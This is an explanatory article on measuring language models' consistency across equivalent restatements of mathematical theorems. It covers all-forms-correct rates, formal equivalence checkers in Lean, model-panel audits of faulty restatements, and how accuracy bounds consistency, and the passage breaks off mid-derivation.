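# Why benchmark accuracy can hide inconsistent answers to equivalent statements of the same theorem

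## What a single wording per theorem can and cannot measure

A mathematics benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to score language models. Each question comes with a known answer or some other way to check a response, and the usual score is accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. Many benchmarks state each problem in only one wording. *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) lists two of the best known among them, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

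The one wording a benchmark uses for a theorem is its canonical form. The choice is mostly habit, since "√x ≥ 0" and "0 ≤ √x" make the same claim and whoever writes the benchmark has to pick one. A restatement is any other wording or formal statement with the same mathematical content.

A flip occurs when a language model answers the canonical form of a theorem correctly but gets a restatement wrong. A benchmark with one wording per theorem cannot detect flips because it never tests a second wording. Jawandhia, Sinha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry* that reporting accuracy on a fixed format implicitly assumes that the format makes no difference. How much inconsistency that assumption hides depends on how a model's errors are distributed across theorems.

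### Three kinds of task

The simplest task is judging a statement true or false. Thomas and Thomas took 103 theorems from a library of computer-checked mathematics and asked nine models about each one in several wordings, with the instruction to "Return exactly TRUE or FALSE". Such answers are easy to score, but random guessing gets half of them right when true and false statements are equally common, and a bare verdict doesn't show the reasoning behind it. Most of the models without a separate reasoning mode also had only 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for their reply, so they had to answer with almost no written reasoning.

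GSM8K and MATH ask for a final answer instead, usually a number or an expression, which a program compares with the stored answer. Jawandhia and colleagues did the same with 158 school geometry problems, each in three forms. For example, a problem could ask for the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs 3 and 4. In coordinates, it would ask for the distance between (3, 0) and (0, 4), and in vectors, for the length of **u** − **v**, where **u** = (3, 0) and **v** = (0, 4). The answer is 5 in all three forms. Guessing the right answer is much harder here than on true-or-false questions, but a model can still reach it by bad reasoning.

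Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. It dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Its main library, Mathlib, is a shared collection of definitions and proved theorems, with about 230,000 theorems according to Rothgang's *Growing mathlib*. A user imports what they need from Mathlib and writes a statement and its proof in Lean, which then accepts or rejects the proof.

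Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, describe that check step by step. Lean turns the statement into a proof state, which lists the current assumptions and the goals still to prove. A proof is a sequence of commands, called tactics, that each turn one state into another. It succeeds if no goals remain at the end. The models they study read the Lean statement as text and write the whole proof in one pass, without seeing the states in between. Guessing whether the statement is true earns no credit, and neither does a partial proof.

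Lean, however, checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. *Benchmarking Testing in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) separates this logical validity from semantic correctness, meaning that the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant, which no compiler can confirm. For true-or-false questions, a Mathlib theorem makes a good canonical form because its truth is not in doubt, but Lean's check does not cover an English restatement of the theorem, so researchers have to check that separately.

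### Two models with the same score

Suppose a benchmark has ten theorems, and somebody goes to the trouble of writing four restatements of each. That makes fifty questions. Two imaginary models, A and B, answer all of them:

| Theorem | A, canonical form | A, restatements 1 to 4 | B, canonical form | B, restatements 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ | ✗ ✓ ✓ ✓ |
| 2 | ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ | ✗ ✓ ✓ ✓ |
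| 3 | ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ | ✓ ✗ ✓ ✓ |
| 4 | ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ | ✓ ✗ ✓ ✓ |
| 5 | ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✗ ✓ |
| 6 | ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✗ ✓ |
| 7 | ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ |
| 8 | ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ |
| 9 | ✗ | ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ | ✗ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ |
| 10 | ✗ | ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ | ✗ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ |
| Right | 8 of 10 | 32 of 40 | 8 of 10 | 32 of 40 |

The benchmark consists of the canonical column, where the two models have the same result in every row, so no statistic computed from it can tell them apart. Choosing a different wording as the canonical one would not help, because B makes exactly two errors in every form. Averaging over all fifty questions would not help either, because both models get 40 right, an accuracy of 80%.

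The difference appears only when the answers are grouped by theorem. The all-forms-correct rate is the share of theorems that a model gets right in every form tested. Thomas and Thomas call it the semantic consistency rate (SCR), and Jawandhia and colleagues, who use three forms, call it Invariance@3. The rate is 80% for A and 0% for B, which are the highest and lowest rates possible with 80% accuracy and five forms.

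B flips on theorems 1 to 8. On theorems 9 and 10, it gets only the canonical form wrong, so these do not count as flips, but they still lower its all-forms-correct rate. A never flips.

A and B are equally good for someone who asks a single question in whatever wording comes to mind, and the benchmark's 80% is a fair estimate of how often either will be right. A is more useful to someone who relies on the same theorem repeatedly, because they can find out which two theorems to avoid, whereas B gets every theorem wrong in some wording. But B's errors are easier to repair, since a majority vote over the five forms would give B all ten theorems and leave A with eight.

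Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, made a similar point with toy tables of ten questions in five pairs. Two models can get equally many questions right while one gets both questions right in more pairs. The contrast is milder with pairs than with larger groups, because a model with eight right answers out of ten must get at least three of the five pairs fully right. With more forms per theorem, a model can make errors on a larger share of the theorems and still have the same accuracy.

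### Being right and being consistent

A is consistent even though its all-forms-correct rate is below 100%. If the ten theorems are true-or-false questions and every statement is true, A answers "false" to all five forms of theorems 9 and 10. The same-answer rate measures this consistency as the share of problems for which a model gives the same answer in every form, right or wrong. A scores 100% on it and B scores 0%.

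*From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024) illustrates the difference between accuracy and consistency with a question whose answer is Rabat. The model answers Marrakesh in English and Marrakesch in German, so its answers are consistent but both wrong.

Jawandhia and colleagues show that the same-answer rate can never be lower than the all-forms-correct rate, because answers that are all correct also match each other. The gap between the two rates is the share of problems on which the model gives the same wrong answer to every form. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, they report a same-answer rate of 63.1% and an all-forms-correct rate of 40.1%, so it gave the same wrong answer three times on 23% of the problems. Those are errors in geometry or calculation, and rewording the problem would not have revealed any inconsistency.

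Published descriptions sometimes fail to distinguish inconsistent answers from consistently wrong ones. Thomas and Thomas report that the same model answered all forms correctly for 50% of their theorems, and they describe the other half as answered inconsistently. By their own definitions, that half could include theorems the model rejects in every wording.

A high same-answer rate does not by itself show that a model can tell true statements from false ones. A model that always answers "true" has a same-answer rate of 100%, and if every statement in the test is true, it also has perfect accuracy and a perfect all-forms-correct rate. All 103 theorems in *FormInv* are true, so Thomas and Thomas wrote false versions of 50 of them by making one subtle edit to each, such as dropping a hypothesis, and then reworded both the true and false versions. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's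 accuracy on the true statements and its accuracy on the false ones, so a model that always answers "true" gets 50% on this set.

The same-answer rate does not suit formal proofs very well, because two correct proofs of one theorem can look entirely different without being inconsistent. For proofs, the natural comparison is whether the model succeeds equally often on equivalent statements.

### Wording, chance and changed meaning

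When a model answers two versions of a question differently, the cause may be random sampling rather than the wording. Language models usually generate text by choosing each token at random from a set of likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most likely token, but at higher temperatures it can give different answers to the same question.

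The decoding method, which is how a model picks each token of its answer, can have a large effect on consistency. In *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022) gave several models paraphrased questions, once with the most likely token chosen at each step and once with tokens sampled at random. By one of their measures, the consistency of OPT-2.7B fell from 37.6% to 14.2% when they switched to random sampling and kept the questions the same. In the models they tested, the choice of decoding method contributed more to inconsistency than anything else.

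Chance is a particular problem when measuring success in formal proof. Olejniczak and colleagues define a model's success rate on a statement as the probability that a proof it samples will pass Lean's check. If a model succeeds half the time on each of two equivalent statements and gets one attempt at each, it will prove exactly one of them half the time, which could be mistaken for sensitivity to wording. The remedy is to make many attempts at each statement and compare the success rates.

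Thomas and Thomas ran a check of this kind on true-or-false answers. Repeating the canonical question at temperature 0 produced almost no variation. When they drew eight answers per question at a higher temperature, chance explained only about two percentage points of the flips in the two models they examined most closely. Randomness seems to explain little of the inconsistency, at least for that task.

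The remaining possible explanation is that the restatement changed the theorem's meaning. For example, "√x ≥ 0 for every real x" is true in Mathlib, where the square root of a negative number is 0 by convention. Replacing "≥" with ">" makes the statement false, since √0 is 0. A reader who doesn't know Mathlib's convention might also object to the original.

Thomas and Thomas found a more troublesome case among restatements written by another language model, GPT-4o. One theorem is that a number which divides two others also divides their sum. The restatement used "if and only if", which adds a false converse, since 2 divides 1 + 1 but does not divide 1. Models that answered "false" were correct, but the scoring would have penalized them for inconsistency. A changed answer is evidence about the model only after someone has checked that the restatement is equivalent to the theorem.

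### Consistency testing before 2025

Most of this early work has nothing to do with mathematics, and its models are long out of date. The figures are now only of historical interest, but the distinctions researchers drew are still in use.

In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (2018), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin already counted "flips" in roughly the sense used here. They looked for small rewrites that change a model's correct answers to wrong ones. Adding a second question mark did this to 3% of a reading-comprehension model's answers. The model answered "How long is the Rhine?" with 1,230 km, but its answer changed to "more than 1,050,000" when the question ended in "??".

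They also retrained an image-question model on examples rewritten by such rules. Its error rate on questions designed to trigger the known flips fell from 12.6% to 1.4%, but its ordinary error rate rose slightly, from 44.4% to 45.7%, so accuracy alone would not have shown the improvement.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, took from software testing the invariance test, in which the tester changes something irrelevant and expects the same output. For example, changing the place name in a tweet sent to an airline should not affect whether the tweet counts as a complaint, but it changed one commercial product's answer in about a fifth of cases. The paper also uses directional tests, in which a change should move the output in a known direction. Neither kind needs an answer key, so both take little work to set up. But without an answer key, an invariance test alone cannot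 catch a model that is always wrong in the same way.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, made small edits that, unlike restatements, change the right answer, such as turning "two dogs" into "three dogs" in a caption. A model gets credit for a set only if it answers every item in it correctly, so one that always says "true" fails. They also warn that such tests can reveal a failure but cannot confirm success, because nobody can try every nearby input. Likewise, a model that passes four restatements of a theorem may still fail on a fifth.

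In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested models on facts worded in different ways. They wrote 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as a television series that "premiered on" or "originally aired on" a network. BERT-large was 48.1% accurate, gave matching answers on 61.1% of pairs of patterns, and got only 29.5% of facts right in every pattern. A baseline that always gave the most common answer was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate.

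Their pairwise measure penalizes a single differing answer less than the same-answer rate does, because one differing answer among five affects only four of the ten pairs. Model B in the table would score 60% on it, compared with a same-answer rate of zero. Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, extended the approach to other languages and found considerably lower consistency in them than in English.

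In one test, a model was more accurate than human volunteers but less consistent. Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Accurate, yet inconsistent?*, gave models two labelled sentences, asked whether one follows from the other, and then swapped the order while keeping the labels. RoBERTa-large was 90.0% accurate and kept its verdict after the swap 64.3% of the time. The volunteers were 77.3% accurate and kept theirs 96.0% of the time. There were only five volunteers, with 30 examples each, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the differences are large.

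Ohmer and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write the paraphrases and translations itself, so a different interpretation of the new wording was unlikely to explain any inconsistency. The model still gave many inconsistent answers, even on simple facts.

By 2024 researchers had applied the method to mathematics. That year's MathCheck benchmark tested more than two dozen models on problems and variants of them, and another group measured how much accuracy varied across paraphrases of the same problem. Thomas and Thomas object that such measures count every problem, including those a model cannot solve in any wording, so part of a weak model's apparent inconsistency comes from its low ability.

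## How equivalent restatements are made and checked

A restatement must have the same mathematical content as the canonical form, but "the same content" is hard to define. Logical equivalence, meaning that each statement implies the other, is too weak a definition because any two proved theorems meet it. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational". Mathlib has proofs of both, so a proof that either implies the other can ignore the hypothesis and prove the conclusion directly. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem, both of which now have proofs in Lean.

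Thomas and Thomas define restatements as logically equivalent statements with the same truth value. Taken literally, this definition makes all 103 of their theorems restatements of one another. In practice, their list of eight permitted kinds of change determines what counts as a restatement.

Lean also has a much stricter built-in notion, definitional equality, which holds when two statements become identical once Lean unfolds the definitions and does the computations. This covers 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 = 2, but not x + y = z and y + x = z, which any reader would call the same equation. A useful definition has to fall somewhere in between.

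### Comparing two formal statements

Most of the work on this problem comes from autoformalization, the translation of ordinary mathematics into a language like Lean. To grade a translation automatically, researchers compare it with a reference they trust. The two may differ in ways that don't change the meaning, so comparing the text is not enough.

One way to check that two statements are equivalent is to prove each from the other, with limits on how the proofs may work. BEq allows only a short list of commands and looks for the name of the assumed statement in the proof. BEq+, a later version, does not need a language model.

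A proof can easily get around the restrictions by accident. In an example from Li and colleagues, the reference is the theorem that two disjoint closed sets in a metric space have disjoint open neighborhoods. The candidate is only the trivial claim that two closed sets are disjoint if their intersection is empty. BEq+ accepted the pair, although its proof of the reference never used the candidate. The proof took the disjointness of the two sets from the reference's own hypotheses and got the rest from a Mathlib theorem.

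A restricted search can also fail on statements that are equivalent. In *ITPEVAL*, Wu, George and Anandkumar (2026) had language models translate competition problems into Lean from three other proof languages. Lean accepted 322 of the translations as well-formed, but only 174 of those (54%) passed a BEq check against the reference. Presumably some of the other 148 had changed in meaning, while others were equivalent but the search did not find a proof. The check cannot distinguish between these two cases.

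SemantEq, the method of Li and colleagues, starts from a list of permitted steps. Two statements are equivalent if a chain of these steps leads from each one to the other:

- **Logical rearrangement** reorders or rephrases the logic, as when "P and Q" becomes "Q and P".
- **Bridge rewriting** replaces one expression with another that a library theorem equates with it. Mathlib has a theorem that a + c < b + c if and only if a < b, so either side can replace the other.
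- **Change of variables** can turn a claim about all natural numbers into one about all nonnegative integers.
- **Structural weakening** removes part of a conclusion or adds a hypothesis.

The last two steps can lose information, so the definition requires a chain in both directions. A step may rephrase a claim but may not prove anything new, so "5 is prime" never turns into a statement about √2.

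The definition does not quite achieve this. Many library theorems hold only under conditions, and Li and colleagues concede that a bridge whose conditions the library can prove might connect any two theorems. Their programs therefore limit which facts can meet those conditions and inspect each finished proof. One check repeats the accepted step without the assumed statement. If the proof still works, the program discards it because the assumed statement was not needed.

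Li and colleagues tested SemantEq on ProofNetVerif, a collection of reference and candidate statements with human labels. Of the 1,303 usable test pairs, SemantEq accepted 65.6% of the equivalent ones and none of the others. BEq+ accepted 61.8% of the equivalent pairs and wrongly accepted ten others. These figures use new labels, because the team reclassified 102 of the 471 pairs originally labeled equivalent. They reviewed 88 of those 102 because their own programs had not accepted them in both directions. A person made each decision, but choosing the cases this way favors SemantEq. With the original labels, SemantEq accepted 51.4% of the equivalent pairs and BEq+ accepted 48.8%. SemantEq still made no false acceptances on this set, though the team knows of one on another part of the collection.

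When an equivalence test allows any proof method, a better prover makes the test worse. Li and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Sol use any method, and it proved each statement from the other for 45 of 104 non-equivalent pairs. Their inspection program accepted none of these 45. When the prompt asked for faithful proofs, the program accepted the model's proofs for 330 of 407 equivalent pairs, compared with 266 for the team's own search.

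Yu and colleagues use a stricter check, a program called ACE. It matches the variables of the two statements, then compares their assumptions and their conclusions separately. If there are no assumptions, it compares the quantities on each side of an equation or inequality. ACE labels each pair equivalent, not equivalent or inconclusive. A pair is inconclusive when the search for a proof fails, which BEq+ treats the same way as a real difference.

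The definitions disagree about some quite ordinary pairs of statements:

| Pair | Definitional equality | Logical equivalence | SemantEq | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y = z and y + x = z | no | yes | yes | yes |
| "x is nilpotent" and "some power of x is 0" | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "if P then Q" and "if not Q then not P" | no | yes | yes | no |
| a < b and a + 1 < b + 1 | no | yes | yes | no |
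| 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem | no | yes | no | no |

ACE has trouble with the second row because "some power of x is 0" is the definition of "nilpotent". Unfolding the definition introduces a new variable, the exponent, which has no counterpart in the other statement. Yu and colleagues list this as a faithful rewording that their program rejects. Of 787 pairs that they judged equivalent, ACE confirmed 56% to 59%, depending on the prover, and declared about 32% not equivalent.

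In return, ACE accepted none of 50 unrelated pairs of provable statements, while BEq+ accepted 94% to 96% of them. ACE's few disputed acceptances involve minor differences. In one, the reference says that a group with 1,365 elements is not simple, and the candidate adds the assumption that the group has more than three elements. The original annotators called the two statements different, although the group's size already guarantees the extra assumption.

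People do not agree on a single standard either. Yu and colleagues reviewed the 1,127 pairs labeled "equivalent" in ProofNetVerif and rejected 340. In one rejected pair, the reference statement is that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd natural number, and the candidate is the same claim for every odd integer. Each follows from the other in a line, but the candidate also covers negative numbers. Whether it counts as a restatement depends on what the comparison is for.

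All these programs compare one Lean statement with another. Using them on an English restatement would require translating it into Lean first, and a translator who knows the intended meaning may correct the restatement's mistakes without noticing. Benchmarks in English have relied on simpler checks.

### The eight families in FormInv

Thomas and Thomas picked their 103 theorems from Mathlib by hand. Of these, 37 are from algebra, 28 are from number theory, and the rest are from combinatorics, set theory, real analysis, order theory and topology. The researchers then had GPT-4o write one restatement of each theorem for every family that applied, prompting it to make the specified change and "preserve exact logical content and truth value". This produced 657 restatements, about six per theorem, for a total of 760 questions including the canonical forms.

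| Family | Example | Planned check |
|---|---|---|
| Surface wording (F1) | "leaves a remainder of zero" → "leaves no remainder" | algebra software where possible, people read a 20% sample |
| Quantifier (F2) | "every natural number divides 0" → "for any natural number n, n divides 0" | same as F1 |
| Active and passive (F3) | "n divides 0" → "0 is divisible by n" | same as F1 |
| Notation (F4) | "n mod n" → "n % n" | algebra software or a template |
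| Connective (F5) | "if and only if" → "exactly when" | same as F4 |
| Comparison order (F6) | "√x ≥ 0" → "0 ≤ √x" | same as F4 |
| Unpacked definition (F7) | "prime" → "has exactly two positive divisors" | an expert reads every item |
| Equivalent concept (F8) | "n is even" → "n is congruent to 0 modulo 2" | same as F7 |

The examples for F1, F2 and F8 are illustrations, and the others come from Thomas and Thomas. How often models fail on each family is separate from whether the restatements are sound.

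The checks vary in strength. SymPy, the algebra software used here, can confirm that two formulas are equal, but it can't check whether an English sentence expresses either of them. A template is a fixed pattern, such as swapping the two sides of an inequality and reversing the inequality sign. The pattern may preserve the meaning, but GPT-4o wrote the sentences and could have departed from it.

"Lean-verified" describes only the formal versions of the 103 canonical theorems. Thomas and Thomas also wrote 18 short Lean proofs about the families and their errors. One shows that a ≥ b and b ≤ a are the same claim, which justifies the comparison-order family in general. These proofs cover representative examples, not the 657 sentences themselves. Lean has not checked the English wording of the canonical questions either.

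### What went wrong in the restatements

Thomas and Thomas reviewed the models' stored answers and found that some answers marked wrong were right. The restatements contained three kinds of error.

The most common errors involved connectives. For example, by the divisibility theorem from the previous section, a number divides a sum if it divides both parts. GPT-4o replaced "if" with "exactly when", and one of the 18 Lean proofs confirms that the new version is false.

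Another theorem says that if s is a subset of t and t is a subset of u, then s is a subset of u. GPT-4o changed "if" to "precisely when". The result is false when s and u are both {1} and t is empty. The connective family suits theorems that already say "if and only if", because "exactly when" means the same thing. These two theorems only say "if", and GPT-4o seems to have strengthened them to make the requested change.

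A change to the passive voice caused the second kind of error. In Mathlib, "0 divides n" means n is a multiple of 0, so it is true exactly when n is 0. The restatement could have kept this meaning by saying "zero divides n", but it said "a natural number is divided by zero iff it is zero", which sounds like a claim about n ÷ 0. All four models that Thomas and Thomas checked correctly answered "false".

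Third, some restatements omitted the theorem's setting. In one Mathlib theorem, the square of |x| equals the square of x for any x in an ordered ring, such as the real numbers. The restatement referred only to "a number", which could be complex. The claim is false for the complex number i, because |i|² = 1 but i² = −1.

A similar error affected a theorem about structures in which addition is commutative. GPT-4o's restatement replaced the definition with associativity, an identity element and inverses, followed by the question of whether a + b = b + a. It left out commutativity, without which the answer is no. The restatement was still given to the models, although it belongs to the unpacked-definition family, in which an expert was supposed to read every item.

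Two annotators read a sample of restatements to estimate how common the connective errors were. They concluded that 7 of the sample's 15 connective restatements (47%) asserted a false converse. With so few items, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly three quarters. The annotators also disagreed fairly often before they discussed the cases. Their kappa was 0.47, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

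The count of seven may be too high. Thomas and Thomas excluded 11 restatements across all families, but they itemize only five as confirmed errors, two of which are connective restatements. They describe the other six as borderline. Either way, the prompt's instruction to preserve the meaning wasn't enough to prevent errors.

### Using the models to find bad restatements

If nearly every model that knows a theorem rejects one particular restatement, the restatement itself is a natural suspect. Thomas and Thomas turned this into an audit:

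1. Ask each model in a panel the canonical question and all its restatements.
2. For each restatement, count the models that got the canonical form right and the restatement wrong.
3. Flag the restatement if the count reaches about two thirds of the panel, which is six out of nine models or three out of four.
4. Remove the flagged restatements, or have somebody read them, before scoring the models.

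The audit costs less than $10 and needs no formal translation and no expert to prepare answers. Most of the answers it uses are ones the evaluation already has to collect.

The reasoning is the same as for a jury. If each of nine models independently has an 85% chance of rejecting a false restatement, at least six will reject it about 97% of the time. (*FormInv* gives 99.9%, which appears to be a slip.) But language models learn from overlapping data and tend to make the same mistakes, so six matching answers provide less evidence than six independent opinions would. Thomas and Thomas acknowledge this, and they used models from five companies to reduce the problem.

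The researchers report that the audit caught all 11 of the bad restatements in their own data. This is weak evidence about the errors the audit might miss, because they found those 11 by inspecting the models' answers. That inspection would probably not reveal a false restatement that every model accepted.

In a separate test that avoided this problem, Thomas and Thomas took ten statements from university mathematics and wrote a correct and a deliberately wrong restatement of each. Eight of the wrong restatements changed the truth value. The audit flagged all eight and none of the correct restatements. But the planted errors were all false converses, the type the audit had already caught in their own data, so the result may not hold for subtler mistakes.

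### The MathCheck ranking

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Model Really A Good Math Reasoner?*, built the benchmark MathCheck from 129 GSM8K word problems. They instructed GPT-4-Turbo to reword each problem without changing the answer, and three trained graduate students checked the results. About 93% of the rewordings passed. Thomas and Thomas classify this check as "Fluency only", which seems harsh, since a reader who solved the reworded problem would notice if the answer had changed.

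They ran their audit on all 129 problems with four models and flagged four rewordings (3.1%). Removing those changed the ranking. The percentages they report correspond to these counts of problems answered correctly in both wordings:

| Model | Before removal, of 129 | Rank | After removal, of 125 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 123 | 1 | 123 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 122 | 2 | 119 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku | 121 | 3 | 121 | 2 |
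| DeepSeek V3 | 120 | 4 | 120 | 3 |

The models started one problem apart, so almost any change could have reordered them. GPT-4o fell because it had answered three of the four flagged rewordings correctly and the other models had not. Thomas and Thomas conclude that the faulty items had inflated its score.

That conclusion needs some care, because the rule works against whichever model disagrees with the rest. With a panel of four and a threshold of three, at most one model can have answered a flagged item correctly. Deleting the item takes a point only from that model, which is fair if the item is broken but unfair if the item is sound and the model got it right.

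One of the three seems to be a poor question. The original asks how far a throw lands outside a certain range, and the answer is 200 feet. The longer rewording led three models to give the full distance of the throw, 1,200 feet. Even for this question, Thomas and Thomas attribute GPT-4o's success to the format of its answer.

All four models failed the remaining item, so it had no effect on the order. The original problem involves 0.5 hours a day for seven days, and the answer is 10 × 0.5 × 7 = 35. The rewording changes 0.5 hours to 30 minutes, and the models calculated 10 × 30 × 7 = 2,100 without converting minutes to hours. Thomas and Thomas rate this as a severe error in the rewording, but half an hour is 30 minutes, and a careful student would still get 35. The failure looks more like a weakness that all four models share.

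The audit flags restatements because most models flip on them, but these are the restatements a consistency benchmark should find. If researchers delete flagged items without reading them, the remaining restatements will make models look more consistent than they are. It is safer to use the audit to choose which items a person should read first.

The audit also missed errors in four of the 40 MathCheck problems that Thomas and Thomas read by hand. In the worst of them, the original says Alex weighs 2 pounds less than 4 times Grace's weight of 125 pounds, which makes 498. The rewording uses "twice" and "doubled" so many times that a literal reading gives 998. In another, "four times as old" became "four times more than", which strictly means five times, although many people use the two phrases interchangeably.

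The models still gave the expected answers to these questions. They may have guessed what the garbled sentence was meant to say, or recognized a well-known GSM8K problem. The audit relies on models giving unexpected answers, so it cannot find an error that leaves their answers unchanged. For the same reason, it missed one of the planted errors in the university test, where the original statement and the faulty restatement were both false.

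### The square root of a negative number

Some questions are doubtful even though the restatement is faithful. For example, the theorem that √x ≥ 0 for every real number x depends on Mathlib's convention for square roots of negative numbers. Libraries like Mathlib often adopt such conventions so that a function has a value everywhere and users can write √x without first proving that x is nonnegative. In a school or university course, √−1 is either undefined or the imaginary number i, so the statement is not true for every real x.

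The instructions were to answer "strictly based on mathematical correctness" and did not mention Lean. The question is therefore an unfair test of accuracy, because a model that follows ordinary usage and answers "false" to every version gets no credit for the theorem in the all-forms-correct rate, even though its answers are defensible and consistent.

Thomas and Thomas report that Claude Sonnet answered "true" when asked whether, for every real number x, the square root of x is greater than or equal to zero, but "false" when asked whether 0 is less than or equal to the square root of x. This pair is a better test of consistency than of accuracy, because no convention about negative numbers makes one statement true and the other false. Claude Sonnet was therefore inconsistent, whichever answer was wrong.

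The cause is less clear. Thomas and Thomas think the model relies on which expression comes first in the sentence. But a model that is about equally likely to give either answer about √−1 might change its answer after almost any rewording, in which case the change would have little to do with inequalities.

The same difficulty affects the theorem that n mod n is 0 for every natural number n. Mathlib counts 0 as a natural number and defines 0 mod 0 as 0, but in ordinary arithmetic division by 0 is undefined. Claude Sonnet accepted the canonical wording, "any natural number divided by itself leaves a remainder of zero", but answered "false" when asked whether n modulo n equals zero. The case n = 0 is a good reason for that answer. Thomas and Thomas blame the ambiguous word "modulus", but that word appears in a different restatement that Claude Sonnet also rejected, while this one uses "modulo".

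Adding "nonnegative" before "real number" in the first question and "positive" before "natural number" in the second would make both true under either convention, so a flip would be much easier to interpret.

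## How accuracy and consistency are linked by arithmetic

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a benchmark states each theorem in seven ways. If the model's errors are independent of one another and of the wording, it will get all seven forms right for only about 48% of the theorems, because 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. A low all-forms-correct rate may therefore reflect only the accumulation of ordinary errors. Before treating it as evidence of sensitivity to wording, one has to compare it with the rate expected from accuracy alone.

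### Nine models on 50 theorems

Thomas and Thomas ran their main test on 50 of their 103 theorems. The 50 canonical forms and 316 restatements make 366 questions, an average of 7.3 per theorem. Nine models from five companies answered each question "true" or "false" once, without worked examples and at temperature 0 where available. Two of them, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1, are reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They had up to 4,096 tokens for this reasoning, and only their final answer counted.

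| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers (approx.) | Theorems with a wrong answer | All-forms-correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.4% | 13 | 9 | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 21 | 9 | 82% |
| o4-mini | 96.4% | 13 | 10 | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.0% | 18 | 10 | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.3% | 21 | 11 | 78% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 93.0% | 26 | 11 | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.2% | 25 | 13 | 74% |
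| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 35 | 17 | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 51 | 25 | 50% |

The percentages are as published, and the counts are calculated from them. Gemini's figures leave out 15 questions on which it timed out. All the figures include the faulty restatements that the audit flagged, so a model that correctly rejected a false restatement lost credit for the whole theorem.

Accuracy varies by about 10 points across the nine models, and the all-forms-correct rate varies by 32. But models with the same accuracy have nearly the same all-forms-correct rate. DeepSeek V3 and o4-mini are both 96.4% accurate, and the number of theorems they get right in every form differs by one. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini differ by two theorems, as do DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet. This suggests that most of the 32-point spread is related to differences in accuracy.

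Thomas and Thomas repeated the test on all 103 theorems, using 760 questions. No model's rate changed by more than five points. DeepSeek V3 still had the highest rate (83.5%) and Claude Haiku the lowest (54.4%), but the gap between them shrank to 29 points.

This is only partly a new test, because the 103 theorems include the original 50. If the answers on those 50 stayed the same, DeepSeek V3 got every form right for about 45 of the 53 new theorems (85%), and Claude Haiku did so for about 31 (58%). The large gap between these two models therefore also appears on the new theorems, but the order of the models between them changes. GPT-4o led Claude Sonnet by 41 theorems to 37 on the original set, while Claude Sonnet led by about 44 to 41 on the new theorems.

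Such reversals are unsurprising with so few theorems. Thomas and Thomas estimate that a rate measured on 50 theorems is uncertain by about 12 points in either direction, and one measured on 100 theorems by about 8. The differences in the table are large enough to separate Claude Haiku from DeepSeek V3, but too small to rank the models between 74% and 82%.

### What a given number of errors allows

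Each wrong answer counts against only one theorem. DeepSeek V3 gave about 13 wrong answers, so its all-forms-correct rate must have been at least 74% (37 of the 50 theorems), whatever the cause of its errors. If all 13 errors had fallen on two theorems with seven forms each, the rate would have been 96%.

Claude Haiku's 51 or so errors allow a much wider range of rates. The rate could have been as low as zero, if the errors were spread across all 50 theorems, or as high as 86%, if they were concentrated in about seven theorems and the other 43 had none.

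With m forms per theorem and an accuracy of p, the all-forms-correct rate lies between 1 − m(1 − p) and p. The lower limit reaches zero when accuracy falls to 1 − 1/m, which is about 86% for 7.3 forms. Thomas and Thomas write that two models with the same accuracy can have all-forms-correct rates anywhere from zero up to that accuracy. This is true at Claude Haiku's accuracy, but not at those of the more accurate models in their table.

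The possible ranges for the two models, 74–96% and 0–86%, overlap, so Claude Haiku could have had the higher rate despite its lower accuracy. The ranges don't show how likely that is.

Jawandhia and colleagues apply similar counting to each form separately. They split a model's accuracy on one form into two parts:

accuracy on a form = all-forms-correct rate + fragile correctness

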